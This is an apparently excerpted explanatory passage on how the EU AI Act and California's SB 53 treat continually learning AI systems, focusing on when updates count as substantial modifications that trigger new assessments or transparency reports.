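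The AI Act deals with continuing learning most directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. This works for narrow, predictable adjustments, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can foresee the changes well enough for deep learning in general. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for safety components in products.

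### California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so it is unclear when a long series of small updates would require a new report.
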